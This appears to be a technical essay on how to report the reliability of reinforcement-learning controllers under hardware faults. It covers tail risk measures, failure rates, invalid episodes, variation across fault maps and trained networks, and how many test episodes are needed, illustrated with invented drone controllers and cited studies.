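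Published spreads do not always change with the amount of damage either. When Friedmann and colleagues rounded the network's weights to 4 bits, the final reward fell from 0.54 ± 0.05 to 0.37 ± 0.03. Rounding to 8 bits left it almost unchanged, at 0.53 ± 0.03. The spread shrank by the same amount in both cases, whether "±" means standard deviation or standard error, although the 4-bit network lost almost a third of its reward and the 8-bit network lost almost none.

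### Dividing by the mean

One possible fix is to report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 6.25% for A and 45% for B. In the table above, it rises from 45% when a fifth of flights crash to 138% when four fifths do, so it distinguishes two cases that have the same standard deviation. It still drops to zero when every flight crashes.

The coefficient of variation is reasonable for quantities such as flight distance and balancing time, where zero means that the machine flew no distance or dropped the pole at once. But the zero point of a reward is often only the designer's choice. Suppose one controller has a mean reward of 400 and a standard deviation of 40, and a weaker one has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 24. Their coefficients are 10% and 12%, so the weaker controller looks less consistent. If the designer adds a bonus of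 400 points to every episode, the flights and the standard deviations stay the same, but the coefficients become 5% and 4%, which makes the weaker controller look more consistent.

Negative returns make the coefficient of variation even harder to interpret. In the grid world that Wan and colleagues tested, the agent receives 1 at the goal and −1 in a trap. If it reaches the goal in 60% of episodes and a trap in the rest, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so the coefficient is 490%. At 50%, the mean is zero and the coefficient is undefined. At 40%, the coefficient is −490%, which makes no sense as a measure of spread. Scoring the same episodes as 1 for success and 0 for failure gives coefficients of 82%, 100% and 122%.

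### Reading the mean and standard deviation together

Most of these objections apply to a standard deviation reported without the mean, and its supporters can reply that nobody should report it that way. No reader would mistake a controller with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 0 for a good one. Readers can also easily distinguish the two versions of B with a standard deviation of 180, because one has a mean of 400 and the other has a mean of 130.

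A reader who also knows the range of possible returns can infer something about how the returns are distributed. The standard deviation can be close to the maximum possible for a given mean and range only if most returns lie near the two ends of the range. B's mean of 400 and standard deviation of 180 therefore suggest a controller that either succeeds or fails badly.

The two numbers even limit how often bad episodes can happen. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the share of returns that fall at least d below the mean is at most

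s² / (s² + d²)

For B, a return of 40 is 360 below the mean, so at most 180² / (180² + 360²) = 20% of flights can return 40 or less, which is exactly B's crash rate. For A, by the same formula, at most one flight in 257 can return zero. These bounds assume that the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation, but a few dozen episodes give only estimates.

Readers cannot tell how much of the spread the faults caused unless the engineer also reports the standard deviation with intact hardware.

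The second is how often the controller actually fails, because the formula gives only an upper limit. Two more invented controllers, C and D, each have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. C returns 350 in half its flights and 450 in the other half, so it never comes close to crashing. D returns about 406 in 64 flights out of 65 and zero in the other.

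## The case for reporting failures and the worst episodes

Controllers C and D have matching means and standard deviations, but they do not perform equally well. A drone that flies ten times a day with D will probably crash within a week. Readers can learn this only if the engineer reports the bad flights as well.

For a physical machine, the argument for doing so is strong. A crash can wreck the drone or injure someone on the ground, and a hundred punctual deliveries do not undo an injury. Defenders of the average answer that a large enough crash penalty takes care of this. But the engineer who runs the test seldom knows what a crash would cost each reader, and a hobbyist and a hospital would choose very different penalties. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate risk by adding up one term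 for each type of fault:

Risk = Σ (probability of loss × severity)

Readers who know how often each kind of failure happens can weight each kind by how severe they consider it, which they can't do with an average alone, as B's crashes showed.

There is also some evidence that the damage from faults concentrates in a few runs. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied software agents that use a language model to choose their actions. In each of more than 4,300 runs, they flipped two random bits in one of the model's weights and let the agent attempt a whole task. Faults raised the average amount of text that their main model produced by 38%, but the median rose by only 4% to 17%, depending on the set of tasks. Runs in which the model repeated a single token (a word or part of a word) until it reached its output limit accounted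 for 96% of the extra text. The amount of text these agents produce follows a pattern more like B than A, although the agents do not steer machines.

### The tail and the middle half

The failure rate is the share of episodes that end in a defined failure, such as a collision, or have a return below a threshold fixed in advance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst episodes, which make up a stated fraction α of the total. With 30 episodes and α = 10%, the engineer averages the three lowest returns.

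The interquartile range and the interquartile mean describe the middle of the results instead. The interquartile mean is the average of the results without the lowest and highest quarters. The table gives all these measures for the four invented controllers, with a failure threshold of 200.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Standard deviation | 25 | 180 | 50 | 50 |
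| Interquartile range | 34 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 400 | 490 | 400 | 406 |
| Worst-10% average | 356 | 40 | 350 | 344 |
| Worst-1% average | 333 | 40 | 350 | 0 |
| Failure rate | 0% | 20% | 0% | 1.5% |

B crashes in one flight out of five, yet it has the highest interquartile mean and an interquartile range of zero, which suggests perfect consistency. Both measures leave out the lowest quarter of the results, so neither would change until more than a quarter of B's flights ended in a crash. C never crashes, but it looks the most erratic of the four because its interquartile range is the largest.

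In a fault test, the engineer is looking for the extreme low results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for a different purpose, comparing learning algorithms across dozens of video games. The interquartile mean is a sensible compromise there, because one enormous score can dominate the mean over many games, while an algorithm can score zero in nearly half of them without affecting the median.

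The worst-10% average also has problems. It barely separates C (350) from D (344), because it mixes D's rare crashes with ordinary flights. The worst-1% average separates them clearly. The worst-10% average also can't show how frequent crashes are once they are common. B's is 40 whether it crashes in 20% of flights or 80%, though the failure rate distinguishes these cases. Unlike the standard deviation, the worst-10% average doesn't improve again as crashes become more frequent.

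The worst-10% average alone is also not enough to choose a controller. A controller that returned 60 in every flight would beat B on that measure but be almost useless.

When researchers score each episode as a success or a failure, CVaR adds no information, and the failure rate is 100% minus the success rate. The success rate that Wan and colleagues publish for their drone therefore also gives its failure rate. The complaint about hidden failures applies more strongly to average returns and average flight distances.

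### A curve for every threshold

A performance profile shows the share of results above each possible threshold. Agarwal and colleagues draw it for training runs combined across many tasks, but an engineer can draw one for the test episodes of a single controller. For a threshold τ and n episodes,

F(τ) = (number of episodes with a return above τ) / n

B's curve stays at 100% until the threshold reaches 40, then drops to 80% and stays there until it falls to zero at 490, because B never returns anything between 40 and 490. A's curve is still at 99% when the threshold is 340, falls to 50% at 400 and is below 1% at 460. If returns cannot be negative, the area under the curve equals the mean, so readers can work out the average from the curve. For B the area is 40 × 1 + 450 × 0.8 = 400.

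The two curves cross at about 379. Controller A is better for an operator who needs a return of at least 300 from each flight, and B is better for one who needs 450. If one controller's curve were never below the other's and were higher somewhere, that controller would stochastically dominate the other, and the operator would not need to choose a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues rarely saw this on large sets of games. For example, the algorithm IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above thresholds of twice the human score or more, but a smaller share above lower thresholds. The ranking of the algorithms also depended on whether they were compared by the median, the interquartile mean or another summary, and the profiles often showed why.

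One of those other summaries, the optimality gap, is the average shortfall from a target, where results above the target count as a shortfall of zero. With a target of 300, the gap is practically zero for A, exactly zero for C, 0.2 × 260 = 52 for B and about 5 for D. It reflects both how often failures happen and how bad they are, and good flights cannot cancel bad ones.

### Separate measures for spread and risk

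Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring spread and risk separately, both during training and afterwards with a fixed policy. They run the fixed policy repeatedly and calculate the interquartile range and the CVaR of the results. They prefer the interquartile range to the standard deviation because it resists outliers and does not assume a normal distribution. Since it also leaves out the tails, they add CVaR to describe how bad the worst runs are. Reporting only B's interquartile range of 0 would reassure readers, even though its worst-10% average of 40 is alarming.

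Chan and colleagues tried this on five learning algorithms that control simulated robots. They trained each algorithm 30 times on every task, then tested each finished policy in 30 runs of 1,000 steps. Two algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the best median performance during training, but after training both ranked relatively poorly for spread and for risk. The researchers divide each measure by the policy's median performance, so the two did not rank poorly just because high scorers have more room to vary, although dividing by performance has the zero-point problem described above. The robots had intact hardware, so the experiment provides no evidence about faults, but it does show that good typical performance does not rule out very poor results in the worst runs.

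Their formula for CVaR needs care when many returns are identical:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

VaR_α(X), the value at risk, is the return at the α quantile, so the formula averages all returns at or below it. For B with α = 25%, that quantile is 490. Every one of B's flights returns 490 or less, so the "worst quarter" turns out to be all of them, with an average of 400. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, use a definition without this flaw, which averages the quantiles q_β from 0 up to α:

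CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_β(X) dβ

For B this gives (0.20 × 40 + 0.05 × 490) / 0.25 = 130. Sorting the returns and averaging the lowest quarter gives the same answer.

Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of variability as penalties during training, not as statistics to report. Penalising the variance made learning unstable. Penalising either the CVaR deviation (the mean minus the CVaR) or the Gini deviation (half the average difference between two randomly chosen returns) consistently produced cautious policies with high returns.

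A measure that works well as a training penalty can still be a poor one to report. The Gini deviation is 25 for C, which never crashes, and only 6 for D, which sometimes does, because two randomly chosen flights by D will rarely include a crash. This makes D look about four times as steady as C. The CVaR deviation at least puts them in the right order, at 50 for C and 56 for D. But both deviations, like the standard deviation, fall to zero if every flight crashes in the same way, whereas CVaR itself stays low.

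Researchers in at least one neighbouring field have since used CVaR. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained software agents to defend simulated computer networks. They write that earlier work in their field reported only the mean reward and its variance. They trained each kind of agent 25 times, tested the final policies for 1,000 episodes, and used CVaR with a 5% tail, or 50 episodes.

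Bates and colleagues also stopped using the reward as the test score and instead counted the highest number of machines lost at any point in a time step. In their simulator, an attacker can take over a third machine and the defender can win it back before the step ends, so the reward reflects only two lost machines. The same problem could affect a drone whose reward depends only on when it arrives. If the drone scraped a wall on the way, even the average of its worst 1% of returns would not reveal the contact.

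### Naming the failures

The engineer can avoid this by counting the dangerous events directly. *MAVFI* measures the effects of faults in a drone's computer with metrics that include success rate and flight time.

Neither of the two measures reported in *MAVFI* (2021), a framework for testing small drones under hardware faults, distinguishes a drone that hits a wall from one that hovers until time runs out. *AVFI* (2019), a similar tool for self-driving cars, counts traffic violations per kilometre, including collisions and driving on the kerb. It also records the time between a fault and the violation that follows, because a longer delay gives the car more chance to correct itself.

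*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) reports how often an underwater robot that follows a pipeline succeeds, flips over or violates the required gap to the pipe. Each rate is measured over 30 episodes and has a confidence interval. Separate rates are useful because an operator may be able to tolerate a few gap violations but not a robot that flips over.

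The same breakdown helps whoever has to repair the controller. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends describing each category of failure and how often it occurs. In its example, six policies trained on identical data had to handle a bowl. One policy missed the bowl nine times while approaching it, and three never missed it that way.

### Episodes without a valid action

Some faults leave the controller with no usable command. Computers usually store fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which reserves certain bit patterns for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. Geissler and colleagues describe how bit flips can produce both. Large values can add up until they exceed the format's maximum and become infinite. Combining infinities or dividing by an undetermined number can then give NaN. A flip can also create NaN directly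 if it changes the only one of the eight exponent bits that is still 0 to 1. A single flip in a weight seldom does this, because weights are usually smaller than 1 and so have at least two exponent bits at 0.

The program can also hang or crash. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre graphics processor while it ran small test programs. They counted a program as hung if it took more than twice its normal time. About 25,000 cases ended in silently wrong results, and about 28,000 in a hang or an error that the chip detected. A researcher who excluded the hangs and detected errors would lose more than half of the harmful cases. Infinities and NaNs made up only 1% of the corrupted values, so checking for them would catch few of the silent cases.

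A NaN does not always stop a controller. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, explain that any comparison with NaN is false, so a program looking for the highest-valued action normally skips an action whose value is NaN. But the program compares the other actions with the first, so if the first action's value is NaN, the controller chooses that action every time. The machine keeps moving, so the episode belongs in the results like any other.

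Rubey and colleagues found a similar difference between an invalid output and a lost episode. When a fault made an agent send a badly formed command, the agent detected the error and still completed the task in 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. No agent recovered when the model got stuck repeating one token, which happened in 1% to 11% of runs. In those runs, the model produced no valid action and the test program ended the run.

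An engineer has to decide what to do with the lost episodes. Suppose another invented controller, E, makes 100 flights under faults. It has a return of 490 in 80 flights, crashes with a return of 40 in 10, and produces no valid action in the other 10.

| Treatment of the 10 invalid flights | Mean | Failure rate | Worst-10% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 440 | 11% | 40 |
| Scored as zero | 396 | 20% | 0 |
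| Counted separately | 440 over 90 valid flights | 11% of valid flights, plus 10% of all flights invalid | 40 over valid flights |

E looks clearly better than A, whose mean is 400, if the engineer drops the invalid flights, and slightly worse if the engineer scores them as zero. Dropping them can even make a controller appear to improve when it is getting worse. If more severe faults turned E's ten crashes into invalid flights as well, the mean of the valid flights would rise to 490 and the failure rate would fall to zero.

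Leaving out episodes is reasonable when neither the controller nor the fault caused the problem. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) excludes 5 of its 200 robot test scenes because the simulator registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. The same five scenes were affected in every evaluation, across independently trained networks. The paper states the rule, reports results out of 195, and points out that without the rule a robot that did nothing would have a 2.5% success rate. A hang caused by an injected fault is different because it is one of the effects the test is meant to measure.

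Scoring invalid episodes as zero keeps them in the average, but this only works if zero is a bad score. In the grid world, where the goal earns 1 and a trap −1, a program that hangs would score better than one that walks into a trap. In a task that deducts one point per second, an intact controller might finish with −60, while one that hangs after five seconds stops at −5 and appears better. Assigning invalid episodes the lowest possible return is safer. Better still, the engineer can simulate what the machine would do without a command, such as repeating the last one or cutting the motors, and record the resulting return.

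Counting the invalid episodes separately preserves the most information. Geissler and colleagues do this with images, reporting one rate for wrong answers and another for infinities and NaNs, both as shares of the images that the intact network classified correctly. They assume that the system can detect an infinity or NaN and repeat the calculation, switch to a backup or make an emergency stop, so these errors reduce availability rather than safety. That may be true of a car that can pull over, but a drone above a crowd cannot stop as safely.

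A report can also score failures and count them by cause. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), in which language models wrote the weights of small game-playing networks, gives every failed session a score of zero and lists the causes. Of the 204 sessions that produced no usable network, 168 returned an invalid one, 27 ended in a refusal, 8 in a software error and 1 in a reply that was cut short.

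When Slooff and colleagues disturbed a traffic-light controller with built-in error correction, 128 of 200 attempts halted the device. They did not measure the effect on traffic because they had to restore the controller's memory after each crash, which would have distorted the result. For other tests, they calculate some percentages only from outputs produced without a crash. They say so each time; otherwise, a reader could take "92% of outputs" to mean 92% of all attempts.

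### Arbitrary thresholds and scarce failures

A fair objection to tail measures is that the choice of a 10% tail or a threshold of 200 is arbitrary and can decide the result. If failure means a return below 350, A fails in 2% of flights and B in 20%. At a threshold of 380, the rates are 21% and 20%. At 390, A fails in 34% of flights and B still in 20%, so B looks safer. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the returns could therefore make either controller look better.

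The remedy is to write down the threshold and the tail fraction before the test. Chan and colleagues kept the number of adjustable settings small because researchers can tune them, even unintentionally, until the results look favourable. Their list of settings to report does not name the tail fraction, although it ends with a general request for anything else that affects the evaluation. An engineer can often tie the threshold to a physical event, such as a collision or a flip. A threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong, but a performance profile lets readers who disagree with it apply their own.

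Failures are also scarce, so tail measures need more episodes than an average does. The worst 10% of 30 flights is only three flights. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*

In a 2019 study, researchers injected 2,400 faults into the graphics processor of a simulated self-driving car. Only 1.9% of the faults changed the car's driving commands, and none led to a safety violation. Each trial took about five minutes, so the researchers stopped at 800 per driving scenario.

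An engineer can choose the tail fraction and the number of episodes together, so that the tail contains enough flights to average. Reporting only the mean and standard deviation does not solve the problem of too few flights, because a sample of D's flights that happens to contain no crash has a mean of 406 and a standard deviation of zero.

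## Which variation counts: episodes, fault maps or trained networks

An engineer also has to decide how many different chips, real or simulated, the test flights should cover. Controller B crashes in 20% of its flights under faults. In a fleet of drones, each with its own chip, that figure could mean that every drone crashes in one flight out of five, or that one drone in five crashes on every flight and the others never crash.

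| Measure | Even fleet | Split fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 400 | 400 |
| Standard deviation over all flights | 180 | 180 |
| Standard deviation between chips' averages | 0 | 180 |
| Standard deviation between flights on one chip | 180 | 0 |
| Drones that make ten flights without a crash | 11% | 80% |

The two fleets need different remedies. In the split fleet, one test flight per drone exposes every bad chip, and the manufacturer can replace it or raise its voltage. In the even fleet, the same test would reject a fifth of the drones and leave the rest as likely to crash as before, so the engineer has to improve the network or its protection. The pooled mean and standard deviation are the same for both fleets, so the engineer can't tell from them which remedy will work.

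### A model with three levels

Statisticians describe such data with a nested model, in which each return is an overall mean plus one deviation for each level of the test:

xᵢⱼₖ = μ + Nᵢ + Mᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean, Nᵢ is the effect of trained network i, Mᵢⱼ is the effect of the jth fault map tried on that network, and Eᵢⱼₖ is the effect of the kth episode with that map. The network has its own term because chance in training makes the same method produce a slightly different network each time.

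Let σ_N, σ_M and σ_E be the standard deviations of the three effects. If an engineer tests I networks, J fault maps per network and K episodes per map, the variance of the overall average is

σ_N²/I + σ_M²/(IJ) + σ_E²/(IJK)

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the same formula for training seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training), test environments and trajectories. The formula divides the variance from each source by the number of independent draws from that source, so extra episodes shrink only the trajectory term.

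The formula still holds if returns are not normally distributed or if episodes vary more on some maps than on others. In the second case, σ_E² is the average variance within a map. But the draws must be fresh at every level. If the engineer reuses the same ten start positions for every fault map, an unusually easy set raises every map's average, and adding maps will not correct the error.

### Fifty flights on five chips

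In an invented test of one network, suppose the standard deviation is 80 between fault maps and 40 between episodes on the same map. The engineer wants to know only about this network, so the first term drops out. Five maps with 10 episodes each give a variance of

80²/5 + 40²/50 = 1,280 + 32 = 1,312

and a standard error of about 36.

An engineer who ignored the fault maps would pool the 50 returns, whose standard deviation would typically be about 83. The engineer's standard error would then be 83/√50, or about 12, which is a third of the correct value. The resulting 95% confidence interval would contain the true mean only about half the time.

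Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. The engineer has 50 returns but only five independent samples of how fault maps affect the controller. Testing 50 maps with one episode each requires the same number of flights and gives a standard error of √(8,000/50), or about 13. Pooling the returns is correct for that design because each one comes from a different map.

| Fault maps | Episodes per map | Total episodes | True standard error |
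|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 36 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 36 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 26 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 17 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 13 |

Flying 1,000 episodes on the same five maps would hardly help.

The problem also arises without hardware faults. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the earlier ones left. According to the paper, treating the jobs as independent would underestimate the uncertainty. It recommends using the whole run as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

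### Estimating the two spreads

The engineer can estimate the spread between maps and between episodes from the test itself, using analysis of variance. Suppose the five maps have average returns of 310, 450, 370, 490 and 380 over 10 episodes each, and the variance within a map averages 1,600. The five averages have a mean of 400 and a variance of 20,000/4 = 5,000. Part of that variance is episode noise, because an average of 10 episodes still has a variance of 1,600/10 = 160. Subtracting the noise leaves the variance between maps:

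σ_M² ≈ s_m² − s_w²/K = 5,000 − 160 = 4,840

where s_m² is the variance of the map averages and s_w² is the average variance within a map. The estimated standard deviation between maps is therefore about 70. When maps hardly differ, the subtraction can give a negative number, and engineers usually report it as zero.

To calculate the standard error, the engineer treats the five map averages as the data and gets √(5,000/5), or about 32. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the margin is about ±88.

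Five maps also give a poor estimate of how much chips differ. If map averages are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 71 among five maps is compatible with a true value from about 42 to 203.

A mixed model estimates the same variances by fitting all the returns at once. It is more convenient when some maps have fewer valid episodes than others, or when the engineer tests several networks on the same set of fault maps. For episodes scored as success or failure, a logistic mixed model estimates the corresponding variances in the log-odds of success.

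Neither method can separate the two sources if each map has only one episode, because the engineer sees only the sum of the map effect and the episode effect in each return. A total variance of 8,000 could be 6,400 from maps and 1,600 from episodes, or the reverse. For the same reason, if each fault map in *BERRY* had only one flight, the results could not distinguish a fleet whose drones all perform about equally well from one in which some perform well and others badly.

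Two flights per map can be enough to tell an even fleet from a split one. In an even fleet, 32% of chips would crash in exactly one of their two flights, whereas no chip in a split fleet would. Among 25 chips from an even fleet, the engineer would expect eight to crash exactly once, and the probability of finding none is about 1 in 15,000.

### Resampling whole fault maps

These formulas apply to averages. For other statistics, such as the worst-10% average, the engineer can use a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the experiment by drawing from the existing results. The engineer draws J maps at random from the J tested, allowing repeats, keeps all the episodes of each map drawn, and calculates the statistic from these episodes. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions of this procedure, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the calculated values form a 95% interval.

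*RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how well robot controllers recover when they go off course, uses this cluster bootstrap in one of its two simulators, with 10,000 draws over 183 clusters of trajectories. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cluster bootstrap with a more conservative hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws the individual results within each cluster.

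Redrawing single episodes while ignoring the fault maps makes the same error as pooling. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for AI agents that operate computer applications, warns that redrawing only individual attempts greatly understates the uncertainty. In the invented test, redrawing only episodes would reduce the contribution of the fault maps from 1,280 to about 128.

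With only five maps, even the correct bootstrap tends to underestimate the standard error. It can draw only 126 different combinations, and its estimate would typically be about 32, when the true value is 36. Redrawing episodes within the maps as well would raise the estimate only to about 33. *HolidayFactory 1.0* similarly warns that cluster-based estimates of uncertainty can be unreliable with few runs.

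A bootstrap also cannot add a kind of chip that the test missed. A sample of ten chips from a split fleet has an 11% chance of containing no bad chips. No resample would then contain a crash, and the interval for the failure rate would run from zero to zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding an artificial individual to the data before resampling, which might help here.

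### Different maps at the same error rate

Variation between fault maps matters only if maps with the same error rate do different amounts of damage. In *SoftSNN*, Putra, Hanif and Shafique (2022) flipped random bits in the stored weights of a spiking neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They found that the same network's accuracy varied widely across combinations of fault map and fault rate, and concluded that designers cannot predict it in advance. Their results are evidence that the map matters, but they don't show by how much, because the paper presents them in a graph without a standard deviation between maps at a fixed rate.

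One explanation, suggested by their other experiments, is that two maps can contain the same number of faults but very different numbers of harmful ones. Flips that increased a weight did more harm than flips that reduced it, because the affected neuron fired too often and dominated the classification. The network tolerated most kinds of fault in the neurons themselves, but lost much of its accuracy when neurons failed to reset after firing.

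*SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) likewise describes most faults in spiking networks as benign and a few as critical. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce a split fleet. If one fault in 1,000 is critical and each chip has about 220 faults, about one chip in five will have at least one critical fault. With 5,000 faults per chip, nearly every chip would have one, so the fleet would be more uniform but perform much worse.

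Stutz and colleagues measured the spread between fault maps for an image classifier, using 50 random patterns of bit errors. At a bit error rate of 1%, a network trained without bit errors or limits on its weights misclassified 32.05% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over the patterns. The random choice of test images would account for only about half a point, so differences between fault maps must account for nearly all of this spread. Limiting the size of the weights and training with random bit errors reduced the average to 7.41% and the standard deviation to 0.29 points. The spread between maps may therefore also differ between an ordinary controller and a hardened one.

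Real hardware can behave just as unevenly. Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, exposed a spiking processor to a neutron beam while it classified digits. Accuracy collapsed abruptly in two of the six runs, which lasted about four hours each. The researchers suspect that faults outside the weight memory may have contributed, so the runs may have differed in the kind of fault as well as its position. They also simulated the accumulation of bit flips 45 times and reported the lowest, average and highest final accuracy.

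Ma and Bloom (2026) used far more repeats in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. They trained eight networks for each of six prediction tasks, such as estimating house prices or the remaining life of jet engines, and tested each network with 400 random sets of faults at every level of damage. Their method, which repairs damaged weights while the network runs, roughly doubled the amount of corruption typically needed to raise a network's error by 5%.

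Each network's result is its median error over the 400 fault maps. The reported "±" is the standard deviation of these medians across the eight networks. It measures how consistent the training method is, but not how much the error varies between fault maps. A median can also hide many bad failures, as in the noisy pole-balancing tests.

None of these six tasks involves control, and the other networks in this group are classifiers. A control loop can amplify or correct errors, so the spread for a controller may be considerably larger or smaller.

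### One chip, a fleet or a training method

Whether the differences between fault maps belong in the standard error depends on what the engineer wants the average to describe.

For one known chip, the fault map is fixed and only the episodes vary, so pooling the episodes is correct. In the invented test, 50 episodes on that chip give a standard error of 40/√50, or about 6. Knowing the map is realistic for permanent faults because, as *RescueSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) notes, standard tests after manufacture already reveal it. The paper's method uses the map to store the most important bits of each weight in fault-free memory cells and to avoid the most harmful faulty neurons, which improves accuracy by up to 80% without retraining.

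Results for one chip may not apply to another, or even to the same chip at a higher voltage. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with a single fixed pattern of bit errors at a rate of 2.5%. It misclassified 7.4% of images when they tested it with that pattern, but 61.6% with random patterns at the same rate. They also removed some bit errors from the pattern, as raising the chip's voltage would, which lowered the rate to 1%. A similar network then misclassified 14.1% of images, up from 7.9%. Chips also develop new faults as they wear out.

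A manufacturer selling thousands of drones has to account for differences between fault maps, because most customers will receive a chip that the engineer never tested. Chips can differ in how many faults they have as well as where the faults are. *eFAT* (2023) simulates 100 chips whose fault rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It retrains image classifiers to work around the faults, and finds that using the average amount of retraining needed can leave some networks undertrained, while using the highest amount needed gives more confidence that they will reach the target accuracy.

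A manufacturer with a minimum standard also needs to know how many chips meet it. The fleet's average return does not show this, so the engineer must estimate an average for each chip. In the invented test, the standard error of that estimate is 40 with one episode and about 13 with 10. Fifty maps with one episode each are best for estimating the fleet's average, but fewer maps with more episodes each may be better for finding the share of bad chips.

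Radiation makes the distinction between one chip and a fleet less clear, because new bit flips and weight reloads can give a single drone many fault maps during its life. The drone's owner therefore needs results over many maps, as a fleet operator does.

A claim about a training method has to cover networks that nobody has trained yet. Suppose the standard deviation between trained networks in the invented test is 30. With one network and 50 maps, the standard error for the method is √(900 + 160), or about 33, and adding maps cannot reduce it below 30. Dividing the 50 maps among five networks, still with one episode per map, reduces the standard error to about 18.

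*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) shows that variation between trained networks can matter even when it is relatively small. The paper tests models on data from individual participants and households. The standard deviation was 0.006 to 0.008 between training seeds and 0.009 to 0.032 between participants, yet leaving out the seeds would have narrowed the confidence intervals by about a fifth. The paper used only five seeds. As it notes, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common significance test, could not give a p-value below 0.05 even if all five favoured the same method.

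Training many networks is expensive, and it is unnecessary for a manufacturer that will install the same trained network in every drone. The engineer should then limit the claim to that network. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026), for example, states that its intervals cover the tested initial conditions for the reported policy and setup. For a controller with faulty memory, the equivalent might be "standard error over 50 simulated fault maps at a bit error rate of 0.1%, for one trained network".

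## What a few dozen test episodes can show

An engineer who tests 30 fault maps with one flight each has 30 independent returns. Thirty flights are enough to estimate controller A's average return closely, but they probably won't include a crash by controller D. The number of flights needed therefore depends on which statistic the engineer wants to publish. Flights that share a fault map are not independent, so each adds less information, and the figures below are for independent episodes only.

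### Dozens on a robot, a thousand in simulation

Researchers who test physical robots rarely run more than a few dozen episodes. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, put the usual number at 20 to 30 per controller, and Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, at 10 to 60. The two papers share several authors, but the reasons for running so few episodes apply to any laboratory. Someone has to put the objects back in place after every attempt, and large networks are slow to compute each action.

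A simulator can run many test episodes because nobody has to reset it between them. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of two controllers that always failed and asked it to repair them by editing the weights. One controller drives a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the other lands a spacecraft. Kundu tested each edited network in 1,024 simulated episodes, all on a laptop. The edits were deliberate repairs, but a fault-injection test also alters a network and then runs it in test episodes.

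With the best edit, the lander landed between the flags in 85.6% of 1,024 episodes, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With 30 episodes, the margin would have been about 13 points. One edit to the car's controller succeeded every time. Each of the other four failed once, when the car reversed into a wall and ran out of time. A test of 30 episodes would miss a failure this rare 97% of the time. The four edits were nearly identical and faced the same start positions, so their four failures are little more evidence than one. One failure in 1,024 episodes is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.0025% to 0.54%.

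Some simulators are much slower. The self-driving simulator mentioned earlier takes five minutes per run, so 1,024 episodes would take three and a half days. But a researcher who tests a small controller in a fast simulator has little reason to stop at 30 episodes.

### The average return

The usual 95% interval for an average from a small sample is the t interval:

m ± t × s/√n

The multiplier t is 2.05 for 30 episodes, as before, and 2.26 for 10. If the returns are normally distributed, the interval contains the true average in exactly 95% of tests. Controller A's returns are close to normal, so its margin of ±9 for 30 flights is reliable.

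Controller B earns a reward of 490 if it doesn't crash and 40 if it does. In 11% of 10-flight tests it never crashes, so the interval is 490 ± 0, although the true average is 400. The "95%" interval contains the true average in about 89% of 10-flight tests. With 30 flights it does so in about 95% of tests, so an interval can be reliable even when the rewards form two separate peaks. It still misses more often on the high side, lying entirely above the true average in 4.4% of tests and entirely below it in only 1%.

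Strong skew makes the nominal 95% interval much less reliable. D crashes once in 65 flights, so 63% of 30-flight tests contain no crash. In those tests, the engineer reports 406 ± 0, which misses the true average of 400. The interval therefore contains the true average in only 37% of 30-flight tests, compared with about 94% of 300-flight tests.

When returns fall into two groups like this, the engineer can calculate an interval for the crash rate and convert it into an interval for the average return. After 30 flights by D without a crash, its crash rate could still be as high as 9.5%, as explained below, so its average return could be as low as 368.

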